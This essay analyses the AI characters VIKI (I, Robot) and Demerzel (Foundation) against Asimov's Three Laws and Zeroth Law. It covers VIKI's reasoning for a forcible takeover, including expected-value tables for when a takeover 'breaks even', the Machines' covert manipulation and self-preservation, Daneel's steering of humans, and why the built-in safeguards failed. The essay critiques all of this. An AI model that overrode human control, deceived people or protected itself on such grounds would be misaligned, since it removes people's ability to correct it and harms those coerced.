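# VIKI in the film I, Robot and Demerzel in Apple TV's Foundation

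## Asimov's Machines and the original Demerzel

VIKI and Demerzel are artificial minds in screen adaptations of work by the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992). VIKI, whose name stands for Virtual Interactive Kinetic Intelligence, is the central computer of the company U.S. Robotics in the 2004 film *I, Robot*. She concludes from rules meant to protect people that she must govern them by force. Demerzel is a robot in *Foundation*, the Apple TV series that began in 2021, who both serves and steers a dynasty of cloned emperors. Both descend from characters through whom Asimov imagined, mostly with approval, machines that quietly manage humanity for its own good.

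### The Three Laws and the fear behind them

Asimov sold his first stories in the late 1930s, when most robots in fiction turned on their makers. He called this plot, and the fear behind it, the Frankenstein complex. He mainly had in mind *R.U.R.*, the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". In the play, an industrialist called Rossum manufactures artificial workers so that people can live at leisure, and the workers rebel and destroy humanity. Asimov, in his introduction to his robot novel *The Caves of Steel*, attributed the play's gloom to the world war of tanks, airplanes and poison gas that had ended shortly before.

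Asimov was more hopeful about robots. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained of the robot that would "turn stupidly on his creator" just to repeat the punishment of Faust. He granted that knowledge brings dangers, but thought people should use it to build safeguards rather than retreat from it. He expected robots to have safeguards, just as hammers have handles. Gia Jung, in *Our AI Overlord*, thinks this answer misses part of Čapek's point, since the play is less about an inventor's pride than about cruelty to intelligent workers. Asimov's robots stay peaceful because their makers have built obedience into them. Jung cites a story in which his robot expert Susan Calvin admits that all normal life resents domination, most of all by an inferior. On Jung's reading, only the built-in rules suppress that resentment in robots.

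Those rules are the Three Laws of Robotics. Roger Clarke, a writer on information technology, dates them to 1940, when Asimov formulated them with his editor, John W. Campbell. Asimov first printed all three in the story "Runaround" (1942), which he later included in the collection *I, Robot* (1950). In substance they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
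2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

The First Law's clause about inaction requires a robot to protect people as well as avoid hurting them, so the robot has to judge for itself what counts as harm. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rushing in to rescue workers from doses of radiation that are safe for humans but ruinous for robots, so the engineers build a few robots without the clause. Calvin is appalled, because such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

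The ranking of the Laws is also less strict in practice. In "Runaround", a costly robot on Mercury, whose Third Law has been deliberately strengthened, receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot. The weak order and the strengthened drive to protect itself balance, and the robot runs in circles until one of the engineers risks his own life in front of it, which triggers the First Law and breaks the deadlock. A robot cannot choose to drop the Laws, because they are part of the design of its brain, but it can behave strangely while obeying them.

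### "The Evitable Conflict"

Robots come to govern the world in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In 2052, four vast computers called the Machines direct the economies of Earth's four Regions, and war, famine and unemployment have disappeared. People follow the Machines' instructions voluntarily, because the instructions work. Nobody can check the Machines any longer, because mathematicians built one artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and continued through ten such steps until the result was too complex for any human to inspect.

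Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, calls in Calvin because small things have started to go wrong. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, and the Mexican Canal is two months late. Output has dropped at the mercury mines of Almaden in Spain, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying men off. The extra steel would cover only a few days of world demand. Waste in the Eastern Region is still less than a tenth of one percent of production, although it was nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machines' first years. Byerley is frightened because the Machines should not make errors at all, and world peace depends on them. When he gave the Machine the steel figures and asked it to account for the discrepancy, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

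He then tours the Regions and finds a pattern. Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant when a more efficient competitor opened in the same city, and the Machine had not given him the usual warning. Francisco Villafranca, an engineer on the canal, followed what he swore was the Machine's answer, and there was a cave-in. When colleagues reran his data, they got a different answer, and he quit rather than accept a lower post. The company that ran Almaden is selling out to local owners. Vrasayana, Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men behind the Almaden company all belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful people who hate taking orders from a computer.

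Byerley suspects sabotage. He thinks the Society's members ignore the Machines' correct answers in order to discredit the Machines. He wants to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post and require anyone applying for such a post to swear that they are not a member, which he says will mean "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties".

Calvin tells him it won't work, and that he has it backwards. An executive who disobeys the Machine gives it data about his disobedience. The Machine can measure this tendency and adjust its next answer so that, when he departs from it, he still does what the Machine wanted. Members of the Society therefore can't change the outcome by disobeying.

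Calvin concludes from the First Law that the errors are deliberate. Because the Machines work for all of humanity and not for any single person, she restates the Law as "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Economic dislocation harms humanity most, she argues, and its likeliest future cause is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore preserve themselves first, for humanity's sake. The Society is the only remaining group that threatens them, so they are easing its members out of positions of influence. Self-preservation, which ranks last among the Three Laws, thus becomes their first priority without any Machine breaking the Laws as it understands them.

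Calvin says, however, that a Machine cannot harm anyone "more than minimally, and that only to save a greater number", which is why Vrasayana has a new job with a smaller salary but is otherwise fine. She also says the Machine's odd reply was a refusal to explain, not a claim that no explanation existed. People would be unhappy and hurt in their pride if they knew that machines were running their future, and the Machines may not make people unhappy.

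Calvin doesn't know where the Machines are taking humanity. The best life for people might be pastoral, wholly urban, a caste society or anarchy, and if people would resist the change out of habit, the Machines will have to bring it about without telling them. Byerley objects that the Society for Humanity is then right, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that mankind never had a say, because it was always at the mercy of weather, war and economic forces it did not understand. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin says it is perhaps wonderful, since for all time "all conflicts are finally evitable" and only the Machines are inevitable.

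### The Zeroth Law and the First Minister

According to the *Laws of Robotics* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Asimov implied the wider First Law in "The Evitable Conflict" and stated it outright 35 years later as the Zeroth Law, in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The Zeroth Law forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole, or to stand by while humanity is harmed. It takes precedence over the other three laws, and the First Law gains an exception that allows a robot to injure a person if the safety of humanity requires it.

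By then Asimov had also grown less sure that a machine could apply such a rule. Calvin assumed that the Machines could calculate the good of humanity. In *Robots and Empire*, the telepath Giskard, the first robot to act on the Zeroth Law, cannot be certain that his choice will help humanity in the long run, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. Before he shuts down, he passes his mental powers to another robot, R. Daneel Olivaw. Daneel, who looks exactly like a man, first appeared in *The Caves of Steel* (1954) as the partner of a human detective.

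Daneel is the original Demerzel. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), set some twenty thousand years later, Eto Demerzel is First Minister to Cleon I, emperor of a declining galactic empire. A young mathematician, Hari Seldon, has just given a paper arguing that psychohistory, a science for predicting the behaviour of very large populations, is possible in theory. A reporter named Chetter Hummin warns Seldon that Demerzel means to capture him, moves him from one refuge to the next, and urges him to turn the theory into something usable. At the end of the novel, Seldon learns that Hummin and Demerzel are both Daneel.

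Daneel's reasons come from the difficulty of applying the Zeroth Law. He tells Seldon that a human being is easy to identify, and an injury to one is fairly easy to recognize, but humanity is much harder to pin down. The Law makes no allowance for a robot who does harm by mistake, so he has interfered as little as he could, and he cites the fact that he still functions as evidence of his moderation. As the Empire weakened, he had to intervene more often, and for decades he has played the minister to hold off its ruin. Psychohistory might show him which actions would help. He says he would even leave those decisions to human beings and act only in the worst emergencies.

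His later career partly bears this out. In *Forward the Foundation* (1993) he resigns when a political faction threatens his position, and Seldon takes over as First Minister. Seldon goes on to complete the science and draws up a plan to greatly shorten the dark age between the Empire's fall and the rise of the next one. Daneel has a second project running on another planet in case the first fails. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set centuries later, travellers find him on Earth's Moon, still at work and wearing out. He tells them that the Zeroth Law solved the robots' problem in theory, but that in practice "we could never decide" what injured humanity and what did not.

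### How far Asimov approved

Asimov arranged his stories to favor the machines. They use very little force, and Byerley's plan for the Society, with its ban and its loyalty oath, is much harsher than what the Machines do to it. The results are good, with no wars or hunger, and later a far shorter collapse. In each case, a human whose judgment the reader has learned to trust comes to accept the arrangement. Calvin had been ready to accept it since "Evidence", the story before "The Evitable Conflict", where she says that a robot would make the best possible civil executive because the Laws would keep it from tyranny, corruption, stupidity and prejudice.

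Those endorsements are weaker than they look. Calvin says in the same scene that she likes robots considerably better than human beings. Seldon agrees to work with Daneel, but Daneel has been strengthening Seldon's vanity just enough that Seldon will never tell anyone a robot helped him. Daneel's second project is to merge the whole galaxy into one shared mind. The traveller Golan Trevize eventually approves it, and the decision is his own, but Daneel had manoeuvred him into having to decide.

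The official who tells Byerley about the cave-in says that nobody died, as far as he remembers. If Calvin is right, the Machine deliberately gave Villafranca a wrong answer on a construction site, and the harm stayed minimal partly by luck. She never mentions the cave-in. No one confirms her theory, which she calls a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. If she is right, the Machines will never let anybody find out.

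A Deseret News magazine essay on the story (2026) concludes that Asimov leaves the verdict to his readers. It omits the "perhaps" from Calvin's remark that the Machines' rule is wonderful, but its conclusion seems right for the closing exchange. The book as a whole favors Calvin's view, since she has the last argument and then, in a short epilogue, tells her interviewer that robots now stand between mankind and destruction. But Calvin believes that Byerley, who speaks for human freedom, is himself a robot, built by a disabled lawyer to take his place in public life. If so, the one character who finds the Machines' rule horrible is a machine, and his horror is hard to attribute to the Frankenstein complex. Calvin's ideal robot ruler in "Evidence" would also have stepped down after a decent term, whereas the Machines' rule has no time limit.

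## How VIKI reasons from the Three Laws to ruling people

VIKI explains herself to the people she means to rule, unlike Asimov's Machines, which never told anyone what they were doing and left Asimov's Susan Calvin to guess. The film takes place in Chicago in 2035, where household robots do the chores and almost everybody trusts the Three Laws to keep them harmless. Near the end, three characters confront VIKI in the headquarters of U.S. Robotics while her robots seize the streets outside. Del Spooner is a police detective who distrusts robots. The film's Calvin is the company's robot psychologist. Sonny is a robot whose inventor, Alfred Lanning, gave him the ability to disobey the Laws.

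### The argument

VIKI's speech is only a few sentences long, and she skips several steps. Written out in full, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. The First Law forbids robots to let humans come to harm through inaction, so robots are responsible for keeping humans safe.
2. Humans who govern themselves fight wars and poison the Earth, and sooner or later they will destroy themselves.
3. Robots have done their best as servants without changing this, so only control will work.
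4. The end of humanity would be a greater harm than the deaths and the lost freedom that control will cost.
5. The First Law protects humanity as a whole, so robots may harm some people to prevent a greater harm to humanity.
6. Therefore robots must take charge, even though "some humans must be sacrificed" and people must give up some of their freedoms.

The media theorist Alan Shapiro, in *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious*, and the philosopher Nikil Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, transcribe the speech with minor differences. The first two premises stay close to VIKI's words. She reminds her listeners that they gave robots the job of protecting them, mentions wars and pollution, and concludes, "You cannot be trusted with your own survival." The next three premises are mostly reconstruction. She refers to the robots' "best efforts" but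 doesn't describe them or explain why only force remains. She says the sacrifices are necessary but doesn't show how she weighed them.

The second premise is a forecast, and VIKI gives little evidence for it. People have fought wars and polluted their surroundings for thousands of years without dying out, so she needs a further reason to think they are about to die out now. She gives no date and no probability. The philosopher Christopher Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, observes that viewers get no reason to think her calculations are wrong. But the film offers little support for them besides her word.

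### From "a human being" to "humanity"

The First Law refers to "a human being", and even that wording supports much of VIKI's reasoning. The clause about inaction has no limit of distance or time, so a robot that foresees a war and does nothing has allowed particular people to come to harm, as has a robot that watches somebody smoke. A robot that took the law literally would already have grounds to interfere in almost everything, as long as it injured no one.

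VIKI gets past that limit by changing the First Law in two ways. She applies it to the species instead of the single human being, which the film site Cinemore describes as expanding the word "human" to "humankind". She also replaces "may not injure", a rule that a robot keeps or breaks each time it acts, with the aim of keeping total harm low. Preventing greater harm elsewhere can then outweigh an injury. Asimov's Machines reasoned in much the same way, though Calvin expected them to cause only minimal harm to anyone.

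Mukerji points out that the film never mentions the Zeroth Law. VIKI tells Calvin that the three Laws are "all that guide me" and says that her understanding of them has changed. The viewers' FAQ on IMDb correctly describes her as reinterpreting the Laws and places the Zeroth Law in Asimov's later stories. Plot summaries often say instead that VIKI creates the Zeroth Law, and Video Highlight's *I, Robot (2004)* attributes Asimov's exact wording to her.

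The difference affects who is to blame. The original three Laws might still be sound if VIKI had written herself a new one, but if she only reads them differently, they were flawed from the start. The film's plot leans toward the second reading, since Lanning, who wrote the Laws, predicts through a hologram he leaves behind that they will lead to revolution (Hartley, 2023, *Reflections on Humanity and Ethics in the movie I, Robot*).

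Mukerji thinks this is a bad argument against the Laws. He agrees with Calvin's objection that VIKI is violating them, because he cannot see how the Three Laws alone could imply that robots may sacrifice people. VIKI would need an extra premise, something like the Zeroth Law. He is right about the logic, since the Three Laws don't mention humanity and contain no rule for adding up harms.

VIKI has a better defense than he allows, though. If her forecast is correct, she injures human beings by acting and allows billions of them to die by not acting. Either way she breaks the First Law, which doesn't rank its two halves, so she needs some further rule to decide. Asimov's robot on Mercury, caught between two Laws of equal pull, ran in circles. VIKI instead chooses the option with fewer deaths, which the Laws don't require, though they provide no other way to choose.

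In an earlier screenplay, Jeff Vintar's draft of August 2002, a computer called Hector also kills despite the Laws, but it interprets harm as narrowly as possible, while VIKI interprets it as widely as possible. The draft is based partly on Asimov's robot stories. Hector murders a scientist by dividing the work among many robots joined into one contraption. They hold the man still, open his mouth, put his own gun in his hand and give him a mild electric shock, which makes him pull the trigger. No single action is fatal, so Hector reasons that no robot has killed him and the Laws are intact.

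### What happens to the Second Law

A robot bound by the Second Law must judge for itself whether an order conflicts with the First. As long as harm means an injury to somebody nearby, most orders, such as fetching groceries, clearly pose no conflict.

Once harm includes anything that endangers humanity, many more orders count as harmful. VIKI expects disaster if people stay in charge, so she treats any order that would keep them in charge, including every order to call off the takeover, as an order to let the disaster happen. The First Law overrides all of these orders, so VIKI can sincerely claim that she still follows the Second. She would presumably still obey orders that don't threaten her rule. During the takeover, her robots give people orders in the streets. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's film review *I, Robot (2004)* quotes their challenge to people who resist, which ends "will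 you comply?"

The Third Law moves up as well, just as it did for Asimov's Machines, so VIKI must defend herself for humanity's sake.

This leaves people with no way to correct a mistake. Suppose Calvin finds an error in VIKI's forecast. Calvin can tell her, but can't order her to stop while she thinks it over, because VIKI uses the forecast Calvin is questioning to decide whether to obey.

### The man and the girl in the river

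Spooner hates robots because one saved him instead of a twelve-year-old girl named Sarah, who drowned. A truck had knocked his car and the one she was in into a river, and a passing NS-4, the household model that the film's newest robots are about to replace, went in after them. It calculated that Spooner had a 45% chance of surviving and Sarah 11%, so it pulled him out. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, he had begged it to save her instead.

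A robot that maximizes the expected number of lives saved would easily choose Spooner over Sarah, because rescuing him saves an expected 0.45 lives and rescuing her saves 0.11. It would choose Sarah only if her life counted for more than about 4.1 times as much as his (0.45 ÷ 0.11).

The girl's youth isn't enough to change the robot's choice. If, for example, she had 70 years left to live and Spooner had 45, trying to save him would be worth 0.45 × 45, or about 20 expected years of life, and trying to save her would be worth 0.11 × 70, or just under 8. Going to the girl would be better only if Spooner had fewer than about 17 years left.

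Spooner says that 11% was "more than enough" and that a human being would have known it. One of Grau's two readings is that the robot may have miscalculated, since the girl probably had more happiness ahead of her than a grumpy policeman, and more people to mourn her. He compares saving her to betting on a long shot in poker because the pot is so big. He thinks this reading is a bit of a stretch, and Spooner's fourfold better odds of survival make it even less convincing.

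Grau prefers to read Spooner as objecting to the calculating itself. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man able to rescue either his wife or a stranger. If the man has to work out that morality permits people in his situation to save their wives, Williams wrote, he has had "one thought too many". It should have been enough that she was his wife. Grau finds the same attitude later in the film, when Spooner shouts at Sonny to save Calvin, even though Sonny was about to help him defeat VIKI.

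That later scene suits Williams's point better than the river rescue does. Spooner is attached to Calvin, but the girl was a stranger to him and to the robot. Emergency doctors with too many patients also have to choose among strangers, and they consider who is likely to survive. Spooner's anger makes more sense as guilt that the robot saved him instead of the girl.

Spooner's ignored plea is better evidence of how VIKI reasons than the percentages are. The robot could save only one person, so on a plain reading the First Law favored neither. The Second Law should then have required it to obey Spooner's order. The robot could overrule him only if it took the First Law as an instruction to minimize expected deaths, so that a difference of 34 percentage points in the chance of survival outranked his order. Robots in the film were therefore already weighing lives this way before VIKI applied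 the method to the species. The IMDb FAQ also compares her reasoning with the choice at the river.

VIKI goes further than the NS-4, which hurt nobody and saved Spooner when it could not also save a girl. Her plan requires robots to hurt people who might otherwise have been safe.

### The arithmetic of a takeover

VIKI never gives figures, so the ones that follow are purely illustrative. Take a world of 8 billion people and a takeover that kills 1 million of them. If robot rule lowers the chance that everyone dies, the number of lives it can expect to save is the reduction in that chance multiplied by 8 billion. It breaks even when

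reduction in risk × 8,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

which makes the reduction 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of wiping itself out and robot rule would bring this down to 4.98%. VIKI then saves an expected 1.6 million lives at the price of 1 million. If she also counts the generations who would never be born, as her concern for mankind's "continued existence" suggests, an even smaller reduction would do.

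Doubt about the forecast does little to weaken VIKI's case for taking over. Suppose she believes that robot rule would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, but there is only a 1% chance that she is right and a 99% chance that the takeover achieves nothing. The expected cut is still 0.1 points, eight times the cut she needs. On these figures, her plan is justified in expectation if she has more than a 1 in 800 chance of being right.

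All of that assumes that when VIKI is wrong, the takeover does no damage beyond the million deaths. But an armed takeover of the world could itself end humanity. Governments might fight back with every weapon they have, or the computer in charge might later make an error that nobody can fix. Suppose robot rule removes 1 percentage point of risk and adds 0.99 of its own. The net reduction of 0.01 points saves 800,000 expected lives, fewer than the million the robots kill. If robot rule adds more risk than it removes, it loses lives on balance, however few people the robots kill. VIKI doesn't mention this risk in her speech, although she has just told her listeners that her understanding of the Three Laws has already changed.

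VIKI admits that people will lose freedom, and putting even a small value on that freedom changes the result far more than the deaths do. If life under the robots is worth even 1% less than a free life, the loss across 8 billion people equals 80 million lives. The table shows roughly how much the takeover would have to reduce extinction risk to be justified under each assumption.

| What the takeover costs | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
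|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 1 million deaths, plus 1 point of new extinction risk | about 1 point |
| 1 million deaths, and every remaining life worth 1% less | about 1 point |
| 1 million deaths, and every remaining life worth 10% less | about 10 points |

Counting future generations doesn't help VIKI's argument. With enough of them, the million deaths become a tiny share of the total harm, but the loss of freedom doesn't, because every generation suffers it. The case for the takeover then depends almost entirely on whether extinction is likely enough to justify making every later life less free. A temporary takeover would be easier to justify, but VIKI sets no end to hers, even though she compares people to children, and a parent's authority normally ends when the child grows up.

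The calculation also favors VIKI by comparing the takeover only with doing nothing. She could try other things first, such as telling people what she has found. If a public warning would remove half the danger and kill nobody, the takeover's added benefit would be removing only the other half. Asimov's Machines, by comparison, caused only some demotions and lost businesses.

### Grau on utilitarian robots

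Grau's essay, first published in a shorter form in 2006, begins with the discomfort some viewers will feel at being expected to cheer for Spooner when it isn't clear what the robots have done wrong. VIKI reasons as a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that produces the greatest net happiness, counting everybody it affects. Grau even considers her a good utilitarian. Her robots seem to use only as much force as they need, one of them says they are trying to avoid human losses, and viewers don't see them kill anybody while they take control.

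Grau is a little too lenient toward VIKI. Spooner, Calvin and Sonny find the head of U.S. Robotics dead in his office, and Shapiro describes his death as murder. VIKI also says that some people must die. Grau's question still stands, though, because a utilitarian could accept one murder, or many, for a large enough benefit.

Grau can see why engineers might want to build a utilitarian robot. The theory gives them a single quantity to maximize, and its founder, Jeremy Bentham, proposed a method for calculating it. Grau illustrates one of its familiar problems with a doctor who kills a healthy, lonely patient and uses the organs to save five others. If the five gain more happiness than the one loses, a utilitarian seems bound to approve.

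Some objections to utilitarianism concern its effect on the person who practices it. This was part of Williams's worry about the husband, and the philosopher Susan Wolf argued that a moral saint who lived only for the general good would scarcely have a self left. Grau finds this persuasive about human beings but not about robots, because an engineer can build a robot with no marriage, friendships or ambitions for morality to override. He thinks it might even be wrong to give a robot such a self and then require it to put that self aside. James Gips, an earlier writer on robot ethics, had rejected Asimov's Laws as "laws for slaves" that did not suit "our magnificent robots". Grau replies that perhaps we should build less magnificent robots.

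Grau thinks the decisive objection concerns the people the robot affects, and redesigning the robot would not remove it. He takes it from the political philosopher John Rawls. A person may reasonably accept pain at the dentist's today for healthy teeth next year, because the same person gets both. Rawls complained that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone in it were one person, and so ignore "the distinction between persons". When VIKI sacrifices some people for the rest, the happiness of strangers does not compensate those who die, and Grau says it makes no difference whether a human or a robot sacrifices them.

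In philosophy, aggregation means adding up gains and losses across people. Its main rival here is the side constraint, Robert Nozick's term for a limit on what anyone may do to a single person, whatever the total benefit. VIKI violates side constraints, but the NS-4 at the river compared two people's chances without violating either person's rights. The separateness of persons therefore gives Spooner a strong complaint against VIKI but none against the NS-4. Grau similarly concludes that Spooner may have had bad reasons for rejecting utilitarian robots, but that good reasons were available.

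Grau says surprisingly little about freedom, and he discusses paternalism, the overriding of people's choices for their own good, only in a footnote. He agrees that people are right to resent it, but thinks much of the offense comes from the fact that paternalists so often don't have their subjects' interests at heart, and the film gives no sign that VIKI is wrong about what people need. Sonny, pretending to agree with VIKI in order to trick her, states the principle more bluntly when he says that the created must sometimes protect the creator, "even against his will". The illustrative figures above suggest that most of the harm comes from overriding people's choices.

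Grau thinks robots that can feel but have no individual identity should treat one another as utilitarians would. He is extending an idea Nozick discussed, that people may sacrifice animals, but not human beings, for a greater total benefit. This explains Grau's title, since the film's robots mostly act as a group and sacrifice themselves for it without hesitation. Sonny is the exception. He has dreams, makes his own choices and asks what his life is for, so others would have to respect him as an individual. Grau concludes that a utilitarian robot may be worth building, but that it should not treat people as a utilitarian would, or advise people about acts that affect other people.

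That conclusion is hard to build into a machine. The First Law already begins with something like a side constraint, because "may not injure a human being" makes no exception for good causes. VIKI gets around it through the clause about inaction, which gives her a duty to prevent harm. The Law doesn't specify which clause takes priority when they conflict. An obvious fix is to put the ban on injury first, so that a robot may never injure one person to rescue another. VIKI could not then have hurt anyone to save the species. But a robot under this rule also couldn't break a gunman's arm during a school shooting, even if that were the only way to stop him.

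### The best reply on VIKI's side

A defender of VIKI could accept that persons are separate and justify the takeover to each of them individually. In the example of 8 billion people and a million deaths, if the deaths fall at random, each person has a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying in the takeover. If robot rule also removes a 1 in 100 chance that everybody dies, each person is much safer with VIKI than without her. Before the takeover, everyone can therefore expect to benefit, and nobody is sacrificed for the sake of others. This is not true of the doctor's healthy patient. People accept a similar trade-off when they take a vaccine that very rarely kills.

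The defender can add that the doctor's healthy patient would have gone on living, whereas if VIKI is right that the end is certain and close, the people who die in her takeover would soon have died anyway, along with everyone else. Even philosophers who believe in side constraints often let them give way to prevent a catastrophe, and Nozick left open whether they should. The philosophy blog post *On the ethics of robots* (Love of All Wisdom, 2012) discusses the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and into one. Philosophers who work on it disagree about the answer, but tend to look for it between Kant's unbending rules and utilitarian flexibility. Someone who takes a middle position might refuse to kill one person to save five and still agree to kill a million to save 8 billion.

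This is a serious argument, and it might justify some machine's takeover, but it doesn't fit VIKI's. Her robots use force on people they have classed as hazardous, mainly those who resist, so the people who reject the bargain bear the most risk. She also never offered it to anyone. She could have asked people, as a health service can ask whether they want the vaccine, but she had already decided that people can't be trusted with their own survival, so a refusal would hardly have stopped her.

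The claim that VIKI's victims were doomed anyway also needs a far better forecast than she has given. Doubt about the forecast matters little to the utilitarian sum, where a 1 in 800 chance was enough, but it matters a great deal to someone who would lift a side constraint only to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. Suppose the chance of extinction within the victims' lifetimes were as high as 50%, and robot rule removed it completely. VIKI would still be killing a million people, each of whom would have had a 50% chance of escaping extinction without her.

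## How VIKI takes control and how the film stops it

VIKI could do little about her conclusion if she ran only an office building. Lanning built her before his other machines, and her main job, according to Mind Matters' *I, Robot Merges Sci-Fi and Noir Beautifully*, is to help the staff of U.S. Robotics with things like security. Her sensors cover the company's Chicago headquarters except for the service areas. The film's production designer, Patrick Tatopoulos, thought of the building as her body. In the studio's *I, Robot Retail Pressbook* (2004), he describes a central brain with veins running through the structure. The veins appear on screen as strips of light along the halls.

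VIKI also runs Chicago's traffic network, as TV Tropes notes, so she can clear a highway tunnel or stop nearly every car in the city. When Spooner wonders during the takeover why no soldiers have come, Calvin tells him that the Defense Department uses U.S. Robotics contracts. He asks why the company didn't hand the world over, and she says that maybe it did.

### The NS-5 and its link

The film opens just before U.S. Robotics releases the NS-5, a household robot that cooks, minds children and balances checkbooks. According to the *I, Robot Retail Pressbook*, the release will triple the number of robots in the United States, to one for every five people. If the older robots stayed in service, there would be two NS-5s for every fifteen people. John Berton, a visual effects supervisor, says his team made the older NS-4 roughly as strong as a human and the NS-5 about four times as strong. Two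 NS-5s would therefore be as strong as about eight people, and all of them together would be as strong as more than half the population.

Every NS-5 has a constant network link to U.S. Robotics, which VIKI uses to update the robots and can also use to command them. When she does, the light in a robot's chest turns red and the robot carries out her orders. According to IMDb, VIKI breaks the Laws but the robots technically don't.

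The film is vague about how the link gets around the copy of the Laws inside each robot. VIKI might send the robots her new reading of the First Law and let each one act on it, or she might override their judgment. The ending suggests an override, because the NS-5s go back to normal as soon as she is gone, whereas robots that had adopted her reading would presumably have kept it.

### The takeover step by step

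VIKI's robots first attack Spooner, who is investigating Lanning's death. A demolition robot wrecks Lanning's house while Spooner is inside. Later, in an empty tunnel, two trucks box in his car and NS-5s climb onto it. One of them tells him, "You are experiencing a car accident." Cleaning robots remove the evidence before the police arrive. Spooner's boss, Lieutenant John Bergin, concludes that he is unstable and takes him off active duty.

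Next, the NS-5s destroy the older robots, which U.S. Robotics keeps in a storage yard on the dried-up bed of Lake Michigan. Spooner comes across the attack, and the old robots switch themselves on to defend him. They slow the NS-5s only slightly, but he escapes. VIKI probably wants the old robots destroyed because they apparently lack the link, so she can't command them, and the First Law still requires them to protect anyone her robots attack.

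The NS-5s isolate their owners at home. Spooner phones Calvin to warn her, but her NS-5 ends the call, tells her it was a wrong number and keeps her from leaving until Spooner arrives and shoots it. Other NS-5s fill the streets of major American cities and impose a curfew. VIKI shuts down every vehicle that doesn't burn gasoline, but Spooner can still get around on his antique motorcycle. The robots carry no guns or tear gas. TV Tropes suggests that they don't need them because they are faster and stronger than people and easy to replace, and that VIKI wants to keep deaths low.

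Some people die during VIKI's takeover. Crowds fight back, and waves of NS-5s overrun the police station. TV Tropes describes a robot stamping on an officer and snapping his neck. If that is right, Grau was wrong to write that viewers never see the robots kill anyone during the takeover.

The death of Lawrence Robertson, the head of U.S. Robotics, is harder to excuse as an accident of the fighting, because robots strangle him in his office. He had unknowingly helped VIKI by obstructing Spooner's investigation to protect the launch and by ordering Sonny's destruction. She most likely has him killed because he could have ordered a recall or had the link shut off. But a robot four times as strong as Robertson could have locked him in a room instead, which weakens VIKI's claim that she sacrifices only the people she must.

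### Why the safeguards fail

The Laws are part of every robot's design. Alex Proyas, the film's director, says in the pressbook that robots cannot break them but still seem to find a way around them. Building the Laws in prevents anyone from removing them, but it doesn't determine how a robot interprets them. VIKI interprets them herself and nobody reviews her interpretation, so an engineer who checked only whether she still had the Laws would have found nothing wrong.

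Tests on individual robots would have been just as reassuring. Early in the film, Sonny hides among a thousand NS-5s in a warehouse. Calvin orders them to identify the intruder, and they can only answer, "One of us." Spooner then shoots them one after another, and they stand still. Gary Varner, who reviewed the film for Mind Matters, calls this a plot hole because the Third Law requires robots to protect themselves. But the Second Law outranks the Third, so robots ordered to stay in line would have to stay there. The same model later storms a police station, though the robots themselves have not malfunctioned.

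Each of the millions of robots has its own copy of the Laws, but the link ties them all to one computer, so they can all fail together. As an invented example, suppose there are 50 million robots and each has a one-in-a-million chance of turning dangerous in a given year. If they fail independently, about 50 turn dangerous each year, and the police can deal with them. If they all take orders from one computer with the same chance of going wrong, almost every year passes without an incident, but in a rare year all 50 million turn dangerous together. The average is 50 a year in both cases, but the linked robots would have the better safety record until the takeover.

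The public doesn't look for such a problem, because U.S. Robotics has promised that its robots are "3 Laws Safe". An advertisement in the film reads "Total performance. Total readiness. Total security.", according to the transcript on Listen in English. Tatopoulos gave the NS-5 a see-through body so that it would seem to have nothing to hide. But customers can't see VIKI's orders through it, at least until the light in the robot's chest turns red.

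The experts trust the promise too. In a scene that ABC News' *I, Robot Delivers More Than the Nuts and Bolts* describes, Calvin tells Spooner that a robot could no more commit murder than a man could walk on water. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, nobody believes Spooner's reports of robot attacks because they conflict with the Laws. People's trust in the promise leads them to doubt Spooner when the attacks should make them question the promise.

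On the morning Lanning dies, Spooner chases and tackles a robot running with a purse, only to learn that it was bringing an inhaler to its asthmatic owner, who asks him if he is crazy. Time's *ROBOT* (2007) calls him "bigoted". A review from the University of Cape Town, UCT News' *Will Smith gets all robophobic* (2004), complains that his rescue by a robot after a car crash gave him no reason to expect robots to develop minds of their own, since it only confirmed how inhuman they were. The criticism is fair. Spooner expected robots to disobey their programming, but VIKI revolts because she is trying to obey hers. He also suspects the wrong culprits, first Sonny and then Robertson.

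### Lanning's plan

Lanning has worked out what VIKI intends, but she controls the building he works in and watches him closely. He can't send anyone a plain warning without her noticing, and few people would believe that the Laws had failed. He therefore arranges his own death so that the police will take it for suicide but one suspicious detective will doubt it.

He builds Sonny, an NS-5 with several changes:

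- Sonny has no link to U.S. Robotics, so VIKI can't command him.
- He has a second brain, in his chest, which lets him learn emotions and decide whether to follow the Laws.
- His alloy is denser than that of other NS-5s, so he can reach through the shield around the one thing that can destroy VIKI.
- He has a dream, which Lanning programmed, of a man standing on a hill before a crowd of robots near a ruined bridge.

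Lanning makes Sonny promise to do something for him, then asks Sonny to kill him. Sonny throws Lanning through his office window. The window is security glass, too strong for an old man to break, so Spooner sees at once that someone else was in the room. A robot bound by the First Law could hardly have done this, whether or not VIKI could command it.

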